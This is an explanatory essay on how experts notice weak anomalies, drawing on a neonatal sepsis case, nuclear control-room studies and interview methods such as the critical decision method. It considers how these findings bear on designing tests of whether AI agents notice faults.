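# Evaluating whether AI agents notice the weak anomalies that human experts catch

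## What is a weak anomaly, and what does noticing one involve?

People who monitor complex systems, such as control-room operators and intensive-care nurses, often suspect trouble before any alarm sounds. They are usually reacting to a weak anomaly, which is a departure from the norm for that context that is small, ambiguous or meaningful only in combination with other facts. Psychologists have studied this skill largely by interviewing experienced people about difficult incidents. AI agents are language models that work on a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. An agent that goes through logs, sensor readings or patient records may do exactly what its user asked and still miss an odd detail that would have made an experienced person pause.

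### The neonatal nurse case

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004), a study of how people first suspect that events are going wrong, includes a neonatal intensive care nurse's own account of an incident she caught. She was supervising a colleague who was new to the unit. Near the end of a shift, she walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly looked slightly rounded. She looked further and found that his temperature had dropped at each of four readings, and that a heel prick for a blood test was still bleeding several minutes later. When she asked her colleague how the baby was doing, the colleague said he seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, an infection that spreads through the bloodstream.

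Klein (2004) tells the story at greater length in *The Power of Intuition* and calls the two nurses Darlene and Linda. Darlene had spent six years in the unit. Linda was also an experienced nurse but was new to the care of newborns, so "expert" and "novice" have to describe experience with a specific system, not with a profession. The blood culture took 24 hours to confirm sepsis, and Klein judges that treatment would probably have come too late by then.

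Linda had not been inattentive. She had noticed most of the signs and had a sensible explanation for each.

| Sign | Linda's reading | Darlene's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature falling over four readings, always within the normal range | The baby was a little cold, so she turned up the incubator each time | A drop can come before a fever |
| Heel prick still bleeding | Possibly a clumsy prick; she did not know how fast the bleeding should stop | A danger sign |
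| Sleepiness | Babies sleep a lot | Lethargy |
| Mottled, off-colour skin | Newborns get lighter or darker for no apparent reason | A possible infection |
| Rounded belly | Some bloating is normal as digestion matures | Food left in the stomach, so the baby was not digesting well |

The story comes from one nurse's memory of a success, and its details differ between tellings. In the article, Darlene asks an open question and is told that the baby is sleepy; in the book, she asks whether the baby has been lethargic, and Linda says yes. Klein and colleagues treat such interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records. The case can show how noticing might fail, but not how often it does.

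### Faults, symptoms and cues

The infection was the fault, meaning a change in a system that threatens its intended working. Nobody on the ward could see it. People usually know a fault only through its symptoms, or observable effects, which here included the mottled skin and the bleeding. Engineers use the words in much the same way. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a symptom as a change of an observable quantity from normal behaviour, and uses "failure" only for a permanent loss of a system's ability to do what it is for.

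A cue is a feature of the situation that a given observer treats as a sign that something may be wrong. The falling temperature was a symptom no matter who was looking at it, but it was a cue to illness only for Darlene. Klein and colleagues ask whether the cue was the separate readings or the change across them, and conclude that people construct cues from several relationships at once. Linda had all four readings. She also knew that she had been warming the incubator throughout, which made the readings more telling because a baby who was merely cold should have warmed up.

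An incipient fault is a fault at an early stage, before it has tripped an alarm or caused a failure. (Control engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a fault that develops gradually rather than suddenly.) Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, explains that conventional alarms tend to miss this stage because they compare a measurement with a fixed limit. They react only after a relatively large change, so a temperature that falls slowly within the normal range doesn't trigger them. Isermann describes an alternative, which is to run a mathematical model alongside the process, feed both the same inputs, and watch the gap between the predicted and measured outputs. On the ward, the prediction was that more heat in the incubator would warm the baby, and the gap grew with every reading, though no single reading looked alarming.

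Mottling, lethargy and new bleeding are all on the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's list of signs of possible infection in newborns, and Linda's unit trained its new nurses to watch for sepsis. The signs were still weak because each had an innocent explanation and only the combination pointed firmly to an infection. Linda's earlier experience may even have made the infection harder for her to notice, because nurses usually worry about a fever and not about a drop in temperature. But according to the Children's Hospital Association's *Unrecognized Neonatal Sepsis*, fewer than one in ten newborns with sepsis have a fever.

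Other cues are harder to teach because nobody has written them down. Militello (1995, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*) questioned neonatal nurses about infants at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, and elicited knowledge that was missing from the nursing texts of the time.

### Detecting, identifying and diagnosing

Detecting a problem means becoming concerned that something is wrong. Identifying it means being able to say what the problem is, and diagnosing it means working out the cause. Klein and colleagues separate detection from the steps that follow, but grant that in many real incidents they all happen together and that sometimes nobody needs a diagnosis. Darlene's first impression, that the baby "just looked funny", was almost entirely detection. She then checked briefly and called the doctor without waiting for a test,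 because she would have lost a day if she had waited until she could prove an infection.

People can also notice something but misidentify it. In a naval exercise that the same article describes, a cruiser expecting a raid of about 40 aircraft picked up six on radar, took them for the leading group and sent fighters to meet them. The main raid, more than 30 aircraft, then came in from a different bearing. The crew saw both groups easily but misjudged what the first one was, so a test built from this incident would measure identification and reveal almost nothing about noticing.

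Vocabulary varies between fields, which can mislead anyone who reads across them. IFAC uses "identification" to mean determining the size of a fault and how it changes over time, after engineers have established what kind of fault it is and where it is.

### Five stages of noticing

A weak anomaly is useful only if the sign is available to the observer, and the observer perceives it, judges it significant, investigates it and reports it. The process can fail at any of these stages.

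A sign may not be available at all. Klein and colleagues give the example of a petrochemical process with no temperature probe at a key point, which deprives even the most skilled operator of an early indication of trouble. Even when a sign is available, the observer may not perceive it. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2016 review of research on human error, divides these failures into not attending to a cue, attending to it but not perceiving it, and misperceiving it.

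Linda failed at the next stage, which is recognizing that a sign is significant. The evidence is fairly clear for the temperature, the bleeding and the sleepiness, because she noticed all three and explained them away one at a time. It is less clear for the skin and the belly. She could see both once Darlene pointed them out, but Klein reports only that she had attached no significance to them earlier, so she may not have registered them. Either way, she had no reason to investigate or wake a doctor about a baby who seemed merely sleepy. An outside observer could not tell from her silence whether she had dismissed the signs or never looked at the incubator.

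Investigation takes some persistence when the first check is reassuring. Another nurse in Klein and colleagues' collection suspected low blood sugar in a baby who was pale, sweating and shaking. A quick strip test put the level between 45 and 90, above the critical threshold of 45. She repeated the test several times, distrusted each result, and finally got a laboratory test, which gave 25.

Reporting can fail even when the earlier stages have gone well. A third nurse noticed fine tremors on one side of a very premature infant and told the charge nurse that she thought they were seizures. The doctors disagreed, and it took her until the third night to persuade one of them to order tests, which showed a severe bleed. The Children's Hospital Association lists failures at more than one of these stages among the reasons hospitals miss neonatal sepsis: staff miss a change because it is gradual,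 attribute the symptoms to another cause, or leave out important details when they hand a patient over.

Klein and colleagues' account of noticing raises a serious objection to dividing it into stages like this. They wrote their article against an earlier model by the management scholar David Cowan, in which small discrepancies pile up until they pass a threshold and the person recognises a problem. They found no incident that fitted that model. On their account, Darlene saw the mottled skin and realised that the baby might be in trouble in a single act, which was possible because she already had a picture of what a baby with sepsis looks like. If they are right, perceiving a sign and taking it as significant are not two steps for an expert. A novice can still do the first without the second, so the stages are better used to locate a failure than to describe how an expert thinks.

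It also matters where an assessor draws the line between detection and understanding. The NRC review's chapter on detecting assumes that operators always know what to monitor and recognise the meaning of any cue they perceive correctly. That may be reasonable for trained crews who follow written procedures, but it means the review treats lapses like Linda's as failures of understanding rather than detection.

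### AI agents, and tests that name the fault

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and working loop. The model selects an action, such as opening a file or querying a sensor. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, usually as text, which the model uses to select the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. The scaffold therefore strongly affects which signs are available to the model. If it passed on only the latest temperature, a model in Linda's position could not notice the falling trend, and failing to report it would not be evidence of poor judgement.

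The wording of the request matters just as much. A focused instruction asks about one target, such as whether a chart shows signs of sepsis, while an open instruction asks for everything significant. The focused instruction tells the agent that something may be wrong and roughly what to look for, so the agent doesn't have to notice the sign unprompted or work out that it matters. Linda would quite possibly have passed a focused test. She had been trained, she agreed that the baby was lethargic when Darlene suggested it, and she could see the mottling once someone pointed it out, but she could not put the signs together without being asked.

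Klein and colleagues observe that well-controlled studies of human subjects also often give people the problem to solve, so they don't have to discover it. The NRC review likewise lists noticing abnormal cues and searching for specific ones as different purposes. It also cites field studies of nuclear control rooms in which the hard part of monitoring was picking out and pursuing the relevant findings against a noisy background, rather than spotting a subtle change against a quiet one. A test that presents five relevant signs and nothing else also removes that difficulty.

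An agent given an open instruction can do well by reporting everything, so a fair test also needs cases in which nothing is wrong. Reporting an anomaly that is present counts as a hit, and reporting one that is absent counts as a false alarm. The nurse case records one hit for Darlene but not how many healthy babies she also stopped at. It therefore cannot show how much of her success came from telling sick babies from healthy ones (her sensitivity, or d′) and how much from needing little evidence before she spoke up (her response criterion). The monitors on her ward went off often and almost always falsely, usually because a lead had come loose, and the nurses had learned to check the baby calmly and reset them. An agent that flagged every odd reading would miss few infections, but its users would probably come to expect false alarms from it, as the nurses did from the monitors.

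## What cues tell an expert operator that a fault is beginning?

Accounts from hospitals, warships and control rooms describe five kinds of cue that made experienced people suspicious before an alarm confirmed a fault. The first is a trend within normal limits, or a change in how fast it is moving. The second is a group of readings that matter only in combination. The third is the absence of an expected event. The fourth is a reading that conflicts with other evidence, which casts doubt on the instrument. The fifth is a sound, vibration, smell or feel. These kinds overlap, and a single incident often includes several.

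### Trends and changes of rate

*Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes a leak at a Brazilian nuclear plant. During startup, when the reactor had reached about a third of its power, a worker walking round the plant saw an auxiliary tank leaking and phoned the control room. The reactor could shut down automatically if the tank's level fell too far, but the control room had no alarm for that tank. The level appeared only on a strip chart, a pen trace on moving paper, on an auxiliary panel. The operator who took the call sent a colleague to read the chart and asked whether the level was falling too fast. The rate mattered more than the level at that point because it determined how long the crew had to find the leak. The chart had presumably been recording the fall all along, but nobody in the control room seems to have looked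 at it until the worker called.

Many of the cues in Klein and colleagues' incidents came from how fast a value was changing, and whether the change was speeding up, while the value itself was still unremarkable. Slower progress than expected can also be a cue. One wildland firefighter described responding to it by setting "an egg timer in my mind", waiting a little longer, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. Weather forecasters sometimes look at variability instead of direction, because pressure and temperature readings that jump about can mean that the weather is unstable and could settle into any of several patterns. Klein and colleagues admit that such moments are easiest to identify in hindsight.

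To use a cue like this, an observer has to know how fast the quantity normally moves at this stage of the work. The display also has to keep a history and refresh often enough to show the slope. In one example from the NRC review, an operator misses a low reading because the trend display's scale is too coarse to show small changes.

### Readings that matter only together

The nurse who argued for three nights that a premature baby was having seizures had evidence besides his tremors. On the second night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and his oxygen saturation dropped each time he had one. He was also thrusting his tongue, so mildly that it looked like sucking. But he had been born at 25 or 26 weeks, and babies that young do not normally have a sucking reflex.

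The tremors alone had not persuaded the doctors. The oxygen readings strengthened the case because they fell at the same moments as the tremors, and a nightly average would have hidden that timing. Only someone who knew what a baby of that age cannot yet do would have seen that the tongue movements were significant. Klein and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the number of anomalies matters less than whether they fit a pattern.

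In a pattern that researchers call "going sour", a situation slowly gets worse and nobody notices because no symptom is alarming on its own. A second fault makes this more likely. Once people have found one fault, it gives them a good explanation for later symptoms, so they may attribute all of them to it and miss a more damaging fault as it develops.

### Events that do not occur

During the 1991 war to free Kuwait, the commander of a US Navy cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, roughly in his direction. He quickly prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that none of the other ships in the area was sending messages about a missile. They should have detected a real one and been warning each other. He rightly decided that there was probably no missile, and turned most of his attention to other matters while keeping up a defensive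 posture.

The silence in this case was evidence that nothing was wrong, but an absence can also reveal a fault. *Haven't a Cue?* (Gertman, Boring and colleagues, 2012), a proposal for mapping the cues available to control room crews, mentions an example. The ventilation system makes the control room vibrate slightly, and if the vibration stops, the room has lost power.

Absences are hard to notice because there is nothing to look at. The commander could not have found the missing messages by reading the others more carefully. He had to have expectations about who would be talking and about what, and Klein and colleagues regard the ability to form such expectations as a large part of expertise. He also needed to be confident that the messages would have reached him, because a broken radio would have produced the same silence. He may have had this possibility in mind when he kept his crew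 in a defensive posture.

### Readings that cast doubt on the instrument

The nurse who kept repeating a strip test for low blood sugar on a pale, shaky baby had several reasons to distrust the reassuring results. The baby was large, and large newborns are more prone to low blood sugar. The baby had also spent almost two hours with her mother before coming to the unit, an hour longer than usual. The nurse thought the strips might be faulty, or that she might have left the blood on too briefly or washed it off with hot water instead of cold. When someone from the laboratory came to the unit on other business, she asked for a laboratory test, which confirmed that the baby's blood sugar was low.

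Her reasoning is close to a common mistake. Klein and colleagues say that she explained away the data and held on to her original suspicion, which is also what people do when they are fixated on a wrong idea. Unlike people who are fixated, she could say how the strips might mislead, and she kept looking for an independent measurement that could have proved her wrong.

Operators of nuclear plants also have to decide whether to trust an instrument when it conflicts with other evidence. In the Brazilian start-up, a reading in one of the reactor's control systems began to oscillate at 12.5 percent power, and the reactor operator stopped the start-up. An instrumentation technician recognised the pattern. The reading depended partly on the flow of feedwater, the water that feeds the steam generators, and when that flow is very low, small variations in it can produce false values. The flow would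 rise only if the reactor's power did, so the crew tested the instrument by raising the power by 5 percent to see whether the oscillation would stop.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a gauge that put the water level in a tank at minus 9 percent, which is impossible. Water was flowing into the tank through a relief valve that had stuck open, and the rising pressure had pushed down the gauge's float. The operators took about three hours to realise that the reactor was losing coolant. They then stopped the leak within ten minutes, but about 63 tons of water had escaped. An impossible reading is good evidence that an instrument is wrong, but it does not reveal the true value. Some wrong readings look normal. Klein and colleagues give the example of a temperature probe that cannot register more than 150°F, so it would not show that the real temperature had reached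 500°F.

Operators have to judge whether each anomaly is a real abnormality or an instrument failure, according to *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues. Alarms can be frequent but serious events are rare, and shutting down a reactor by mistake is expensive, so operators look for other indications that agree with an alarm before they accept it. This strict response criterion is sensible when most alarms are false, but it will tend to delay their response to a real fault that shows on only one instrument.

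### Sound, vibration, smell and touch

Operators notice some cues only because they are physically present. Gertman and colleagues mention the slight vibration when large equipment starts or stops, and the noise of water hammer, a pressure surge in a pipe. The NRC review adds the smell of burning wire, although it treats sight and hearing as the main senses in a control room and gives only some weight to touch. The first person to notice the leaking tank in Brazil was also out in the plant, not at the panels.

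Surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions, using a camera and long instruments, told Klein and colleagues that they miss the "feel" they have in open surgery. Converting to an open operation lets them handle the tissue and see it directly. One surgeon said the team would convert if they had not positively identified the duct from the gallbladder in another five minutes. The surgeon treated the lack of a clear view as a danger sign in itself and was prepared to accept a bigger operation to get more information.

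There is less evidence for this group of cues than for the others. Gertman and colleagues compiled their list from the literature and the experience of human factors specialists, and the NRC review mentions the burning wire only as an example. The surgeons' remarks come from a few interviews. None of these sources records an incident in which a sound or a smell gave the first warning. Even so, an observer who receives only numbers and text, as most AI agents do, cannot use such a cue unless someone installs a sensor or writes down what they heard or smelled.

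### Noticing against a noisy background

People tend to tell stories about eventful shifts. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, instead studied operators during normal operation at two nuclear plants with different control room interfaces. An earlier conference paper, *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), apparently covers the same fieldwork and reports 27 operators and more than 200 hours of observation and interviews.

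In Mumaw and colleagues' view, operators at these nuclear plants found it hard to pick out and pursue the findings that mattered because the background was so noisy. A plant has thousands of parameters that an operator could monitor, and the operators fit their monitoring around the other work of running it. Equipment was also failing all the time. Most of these failures did not threaten safety, but many had to wait until a shutdown for repair, so the operators had to remember what was broken and interpret everything else accordingly. Their work differed from the common view of monitoring a healthy plant as a vigilance task, in which a person watches a steady scene and waits for a rare, faint signal.

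The size of a deviation can be a poor guide to its importance. A gauge reading far from normal may be one that operators already know is broken, while a slight drift in another gauge may be the start of a serious fault. An observer who did not know the plant's recent history would struggle to tell the two apart.

The operators coped partly by changing the interface. They made important information stand out and removed meaningless changes. They also created information that the designers had not provided, and arranged displays and alarms to reduce their own mental work. Computer-based alarm systems give operators official ways to do this. Those described by O'Hara and colleagues let operators sort alarms, change the values that trigger them, and set temporary ones. For example, an operator uneasy about a slowly falling level could set a temporary alarm just below the current reading and then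 look elsewhere.

O'Hara and colleagues distinguish data-driven monitoring, in which operators notice whatever flashes, sounds or changes quickly, from knowledge-driven monitoring, in which they look where they expect to find something useful. The temporary alarm combines the two, since the operator uses knowledge to choose what to monitor and then relies on the alarm to monitor it.

In the Brazilian study, Carvalho and colleagues watched five groups of operators for about 24 hours in total, during a shutdown and a start-up. The plant's alarm system did not adjust to the state of the reactor, so when technicians began instrument tests just after a shutdown, meaningless alarms sounded continually. The only way to silence them was to interfere with the equipment inside a cabinet, which was against the rules. The supervisor suggested doing this, and Carvalho and colleagues thought it would have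 helped, but in the end he stopped the tests. He tried again later and stopped them a second time. The tests were also setting off the plant's automatic systems, and the reactor operator complained that the crew could not tell whether a stoppage came from the tests or from a real problem at the plant.

The two plants in the original study had older control rooms with mostly hard-wired instruments. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, repeated the fieldwork in a newer, computer-based control room, observing 11 operators for about 88 hours. These operators used many of the same strategies but usually carried them out differently. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, another paper on the newer plant, adds that operators in a computer-based room need to know more about the interface itself.

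Computer screens show only a small part of the available information at a time. O'Hara and colleagues explain that operators in older control rooms monitor mainly by looking, while those in computer-based rooms have to page through displays. They will miss a cue on an unopened page unless they have a reason to open it. An AI agent that has to request each reading with a tool is in much the same position.

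Field observation shows what operators do on a normal shift, but not how many early faults they miss, because the observers do not know which faults were present. Measuring how much the operators' changes to the interface improved their detection would require a controlled comparison.

### Why people miss the cues

The NRC review groups the research on failures to notice under five headings: the quality of the cue, vigilance, attention, expectation and working memory. Fatigue and divided attention can hide almost any cue. Trends are particularly vulnerable to change blindness, in which a person looks away from an indicator, looks back, and doesn't realise that it has changed. An operator comparing two readings that matter only together relies on working memory, and can forget one when distracted by something more conspicuous.

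Expectation is the most awkward of the five because it can both help and hinder detection. Operators need expectations to notice that an event has failed to occur. But an operator with a theory about the state of the plant tends to look for evidence that supports it, and may rely on one favourite indicator while neglecting others that contradict it. O'Hara and colleagues similarly say that predicting how the plant should behave makes it easier to control but can make a subtle failure harder to detect, because the operator may reinterpret an unexpected symptom to fit the prediction.

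The reviewers found almost no studies of sensation and perception in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from basic psychology, aviation and other fields, reasoning that people's senses work in much the same way everywhere. That is reasonable for the legibility of a display but less convincing for expectations, which depend on what a person knows about a particular plant. The reviewers also assumed that operators recognise the meaning of any cue they perceive, which largely rules out cases like the blood sugar test. They mention one exception, a miscalibrated level indicator. Operators who compare it with other instruments and notice that it isn't behaving as it should may still be able to work out the real level.

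### How cues become suspicion

Researchers disagree about how cues like these lead a person to think that something is wrong. In Cowan's 1986 threshold model, as Klein and colleagues summarise it, the difference between what is happening and what the person wants to happen accumulates. The person becomes aware of it only when it reaches a threshold, and then decides whether it is a problem. Cowan did not base the model on observations of people detecting problems.

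Klein and colleagues accept much of what Cowan wrote about the factors that affect detection, but they think the model leaves out the hardest part, recognising that a difference is meaningful. In their account, people understand a situation through a frame, which is a story or pattern that explains the data they have and guides their search for more. The frame also determines what counts as data. The falling temperature in the neonatal case was a warning only inside the frame "this baby may have an infection". People detect a problem when they begin to doubt their frame.

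If a sign has meaning only within a frame, it is hard to see how it could overturn that frame. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and trace it to the philosopher Harald Høffding, who asked in the nineteenth century how anyone can recognise a thing before knowing what it is. They answer that in subtle cases, such as the neonatal nurse's first glance, noticing the sign and changing the frame are a single act.

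The accounts also disagree about what a cue departs from. Cowan says it departs from what the person wants, while Klein and colleagues say it departs from what the person expects. The Exocet report supports the second view, because the commander had no reason to want the other ships to announce a missile, and their silence mattered only because he did not expect it. But the two views are compatible. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish abnormal findings, which depart from how the plant is meant to work, from unexpected findings, which depart from the operator's current understanding. For example, an alarm during a planned test is abnormal but expected, while a temperature that stays within limits but fails to rise when it should is unexpected but not abnormal. They argue that an abnormal finding leads operators to plan a response, while an unexpected one leads them to look for an explanation.

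The evidence for the second account is suggestive at best. Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incidents that they and others had collected in earlier interviews with neonatal nurses, fire commanders, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and carried out eight new interviews. They did not code the incidents or count how often each pattern occurred, and they say they aimed to generate hypotheses, not test them. They found no incident that fitted Cowan's model, but they had mainly chosen incidents with subtle cues, where a steady build-up of obvious differences was least likely. They also concede that in some incidents people became concerned after seeing several anomalies, which is consistent with Cowan, though they suspect that the extra signs mattered because they confirmed one another. If differences do accumulate unnoticed, interviews would also miss the process, because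 people could describe only the moment when they became aware of it.

An experiment could separate the two accounts. Two groups of operators would work through the same scenario and eventually see the same strong evidence that their understanding is wrong. Before that, one group would see several minor anomalies, each with an innocent explanation, and the other would see none. If anomalies add up, the first group should change its mind sooner. As an invented example, if a minor anomaly scores one point, the strong evidence scores three, and people change their minds at four, the strong evidence is enough only for operators who have already seen a minor anomaly. Klein and colleagues predict the opposite, because people who have explained away the minor anomalies will be more committed to their frame. The strong evidence will then affect them less, until at some point they abandon the frame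 suddenly.

Only a clear disadvantage for the group that saw the minor anomalies would count strongly against accumulation. A supporter of Cowan could account for equal performance by saying that an anomaly scores nothing once a person has explained it away. The experimenters would also have to check that people had noticed the minor anomalies, since nobody can explain away something they have not noticed. Klein and colleagues left the experiment for future research.

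If people combine weak signs as evidence of a fault, adding more of them to a test scenario makes the fault easier to detect. If people explain the signs away, adding more can make the fault harder to detect, especially when the signs come early and one at a time.

### What each kind of cue requires

Every cue depends both on what the observer knows and on what data the observer receives.

| Kind of cue | Knowledge required | Data channel required |
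|---|---|---|
| Trend or change of rate within normal limits | How fast the quantity normally changes at this stage of the work | A history of readings, updated often enough and on a fine enough scale to show the slope |
| Readings that matter only together | Which combinations point to a particular fault, and which innocent explanations they rule out | All the relevant readings, with times that allow the observer to match them |
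| Expected event that does not occur | What should happen, when, and who or what should report it | A record of the events that did occur, and some assurance that the channel is working |
| Reading that conflicts with other evidence | How the instrument works and fails, and which equipment is already faulty | A second, independent measurement, or direct observation of the thing measured |
| Sound, vibration, smell or feel | What the equipment, room or tissue is like when all is well | Physical presence, a suitable sensor, or a report from someone on the spot |

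## How do researchers uncover cues that experts cannot readily describe?

Experts can act on a cue without being able to say what it is. In the year after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, researchers watched control room operators deal with simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. In several cases, they noticed one operator moving to the reactor's displays and controls but could not tell how he knew to look there. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. The cue appears to have been the sound of the mechanical counters that showed the position of the reactor's control rods. The counters clicked when the rods moved, so an operator could hear from across the room that something was happening to the reactor.

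The operators had tacit knowledge, which shows in what people do but which they cannot readily put into words. Asking such people "How did you know?" often reveals little, so researchers use cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people attend to, know and decide. Most of the incidents that Klein and colleagues reviewed came from one of these methods, the critical decision method, in which an interviewer goes through one difficult past incident several times with probing questions.

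### The critical decision method, pass by pass

The interviewer first asks for a specific incident, because a nurse who is asked a general question, such as how to recognise a sick baby, may simply recite what she learned in training. Taylor (2007), in *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge Using the Critical Decision Interview Method*, describes the aim as getting beyond people's "espoused theories", their own accounts of how they work, to what they actually do.

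The choice of incident affects what the interviewer can learn. Militello, who studied how nurses recognise the bowel disease necrotizing enterocolitis (NEC), first asked each nurse for a case in which they had correctly suspected NEC (a hit). After covering that case fully, the interviewers asked for one in which the nurse had suspected it wrongly (a false alarm), and one in which the nurse had blamed another problem or missed the early signs (a miss). This keeps a collection from consisting entirely of successes, though the nurses still decided which cases to tell.

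The nurse gives a brief overview of the incident, then goes through it again while the interviewer builds a timeline. On the next pass, they mark the decision points, where the nurse made a judgement or came to see the situation differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the nurse could see, hear or read at that moment, and what the nurse expected to happen next. Questions about expectations are particularly useful for finding cues that consist of something failing to happen, which people rarely mention unprompted. The last pass uses "what if" questions, such as whether the nurse would still have worried if one of the signs had been absent.

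Interviewers who use the method prepare a guide but improvise follow-up questions based on each person's answers, so the questions and their order vary between interviews. This lets them pursue a cue that nobody anticipated, but two interviewers might get different cues from the same nurse.

In an invented example, a nurse recalls a premature baby who turned out to have NEC. The timeline shows that the nurse first became uneasy at 3 a.m., and the interviewer asks about that moment.

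| Question about 3 a.m. | What goes into the cue record |
|---|---|
| What did you notice? | The belly measured a centimetre more than at midnight, and milk from the last feed was still in the stomach |
| How did you find that out? | With a tape measure, and by drawing back the stomach contents through the feeding tube |
| What did you think was going on? | Probably slow digestion, which is common in premature babies, but possibly early NEC |
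| If it was NEC, what did you expect next? | Blood in the stool, poorer colour, pauses in breathing |
| What did you do? | Looked up the earlier measurements and measured again an hour later |
| What if the stomach had been empty? | She would have waited until the next feed |
| What might a new nurse have missed? | A new nurse would probably have charted both findings without connecting them |

A textbook might list a swollen belly as a sign of NEC. The record also shows when the sign appeared, how anyone could have known about it, what harmless cause could also have explained it, and which other finding made it worth pursuing. Someone turning the incident into a test item would need all of these details.

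### What interviews with neonatal nurses found

Darlene's story of the baby with sepsis came from a project in which Crandall and Calderwood (1989) interviewed 19 neonatal intensive care nurses. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), who discuss the same incident, reported that the critical decision method got more information from nurses than ordinary questioning did. They used the results to write a guide to the early signs of sepsis, including some that were missing from the medical literature of the time. The grant record for the work, on the funding database Grantome, describes a plan to summarise the interviews in a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have highly experienced and novice nurses judge whether it was valid and useful.

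A sign that is missing from the literature may be a real discovery or an untested belief among nurses. Nurses who work together could easily pick up the same mistaken belief from one another, so their agreement that a guide is sensible would not show which it is. Finding out would require comparing how often each sign appears in babies who develop sepsis and in babies who do not.

Militello describes in more detail how researchers get from interviews to a list of cues. The participants came from three hospitals. Fourteen were nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care. Another five had one to three years in such units. Each interview lasted 1.5 to 2 hours.

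The researchers transcribed the interviews and divided each incident at the points where the nurse's assessment changed. This gave 117 assessments, or just under four per incident. For each one, they coded which cues the nurse had seen or looked for, how concerned the nurse was on a four-level scale, whether the nurse suspected NEC, and what the nurse did. Two people independently coded 24 of the assessments as a check. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for the level of concern, but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions. So different readers can find much the same cues in a transcript, but their agreement doesn't show whether the nurse remembered those cues correctly.

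Coding the level of concern made it possible to see which cues belonged to which stage. The nurses mentioned a growing belly in 8 of the 28 assessments at the first level of concern, 9 of the 20 at the second, 19 of the 43 at the third and 5 of the 26 at the fourth. It was most prominent, in other words, while they were moderately worried. The nursing texts of the time often listed the signs of NEC without separating early ones from late ones. Militello sorted them into three groups:

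- **Early signs in the gut**, such as a growing belly, vomiting, milk left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool.
- **Signs of infection**, such as a change in colour or activity, an unstable temperature, more frequent pauses in breathing, and the "look of the baby".
- **Late signs in the gut**, such as a hard or discoloured belly, no bowel sounds and visible blood in the stool.

The experienced nurses began to suspect NEC when they saw one or two early gut signs, and looked for more. If they found at least two, together with signs of infection, they usually told a doctor or the charge nurse so that the baby's feeds could be stopped. If they saw any late sign, they called a doctor at once. They needed rules about combinations because each early sign is likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay in the unit, whether or not the baby has NEC. They also searched the chart for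 an explanation whenever a sign looked out of range for that baby.

One item in the list, the "look of the baby", is barely a description. Only a nurse who already knows what a sick baby looks like could use it, so the interviews had located some tacit knowledge without putting it into words.

Militello's results are better evidence of what nurses look for than of what experience adds. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses, and suggests that the less experienced group may have had too much experience, since all of them had been nursing for at least two years. Five people is also too few to reveal anything but a large difference. The interviews also began by asking for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected NEC, which would tend to make both groups look competent.

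Researchers still use the method. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a conference review, found 11 articles reporting eight separate nursing studies, five of which looked at the cues and factors that nurses use. More recently, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, planned training for nursing students on sepsis, this time in adult patients. They used the interviews to model the main decisions in recognising sepsis and to build realistic simulation scenarios. They also ran a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds, until its views converge. The panel of leaders in sepsis care agreed on how to teach early recognition and what the curriculum should contain.

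Combining interviews with a panel makes sense for designing a course, because the interviews supply concrete cases and the panel can stop one nurse's unusual experience from dominating the curriculum. But the panel is a weak check on the cues. Its experts can agree only on cues that at least one of them can state, and they may all have learned the same wrong thing.

### Observation, thinking aloud, eye tracking and withheld cues

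Interviews about memorable incidents leave out much of what people do on an ordinary day, so researchers often combine them with observation. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes doing this in a neonatal unit due to receive FLORENCE, a computer system that advises on ventilator settings. The researchers first analysed how people worked in the unit and then used the critical decision method. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses, combined group interviews, in which nurses told stories from their practice, with close observation and long personal interviews of some of them. It concludes that nurses at different skill levels notice and respond to different things in the same surroundings, to the point of living in different "clinical worlds".

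An observer can see things that an expert would never think to mention. Nobody in the simulator volunteered that they listened for activity at the reactor panel, and the researchers realized there was something to explain only because they saw the operator move. They could tell from watching him that he had responded to something, but not what it was.

Researchers can also ask experts to think aloud, saying what they are looking at and considering while they do the task. In work that Klein and colleagues drew on, Dominguez and her colleagues showed surgeons videotapes of real gallbladder operations and recorded their comments on the cues they saw, what they predicted and how comfortable they felt. A surgeon commenting on a video doesn't have to remember the cues and doesn't yet know how the operation ends. Several surgeons can also watch the same tape, so a researcher can compare what each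 one notices, which is impossible when every interview is about a different incident.

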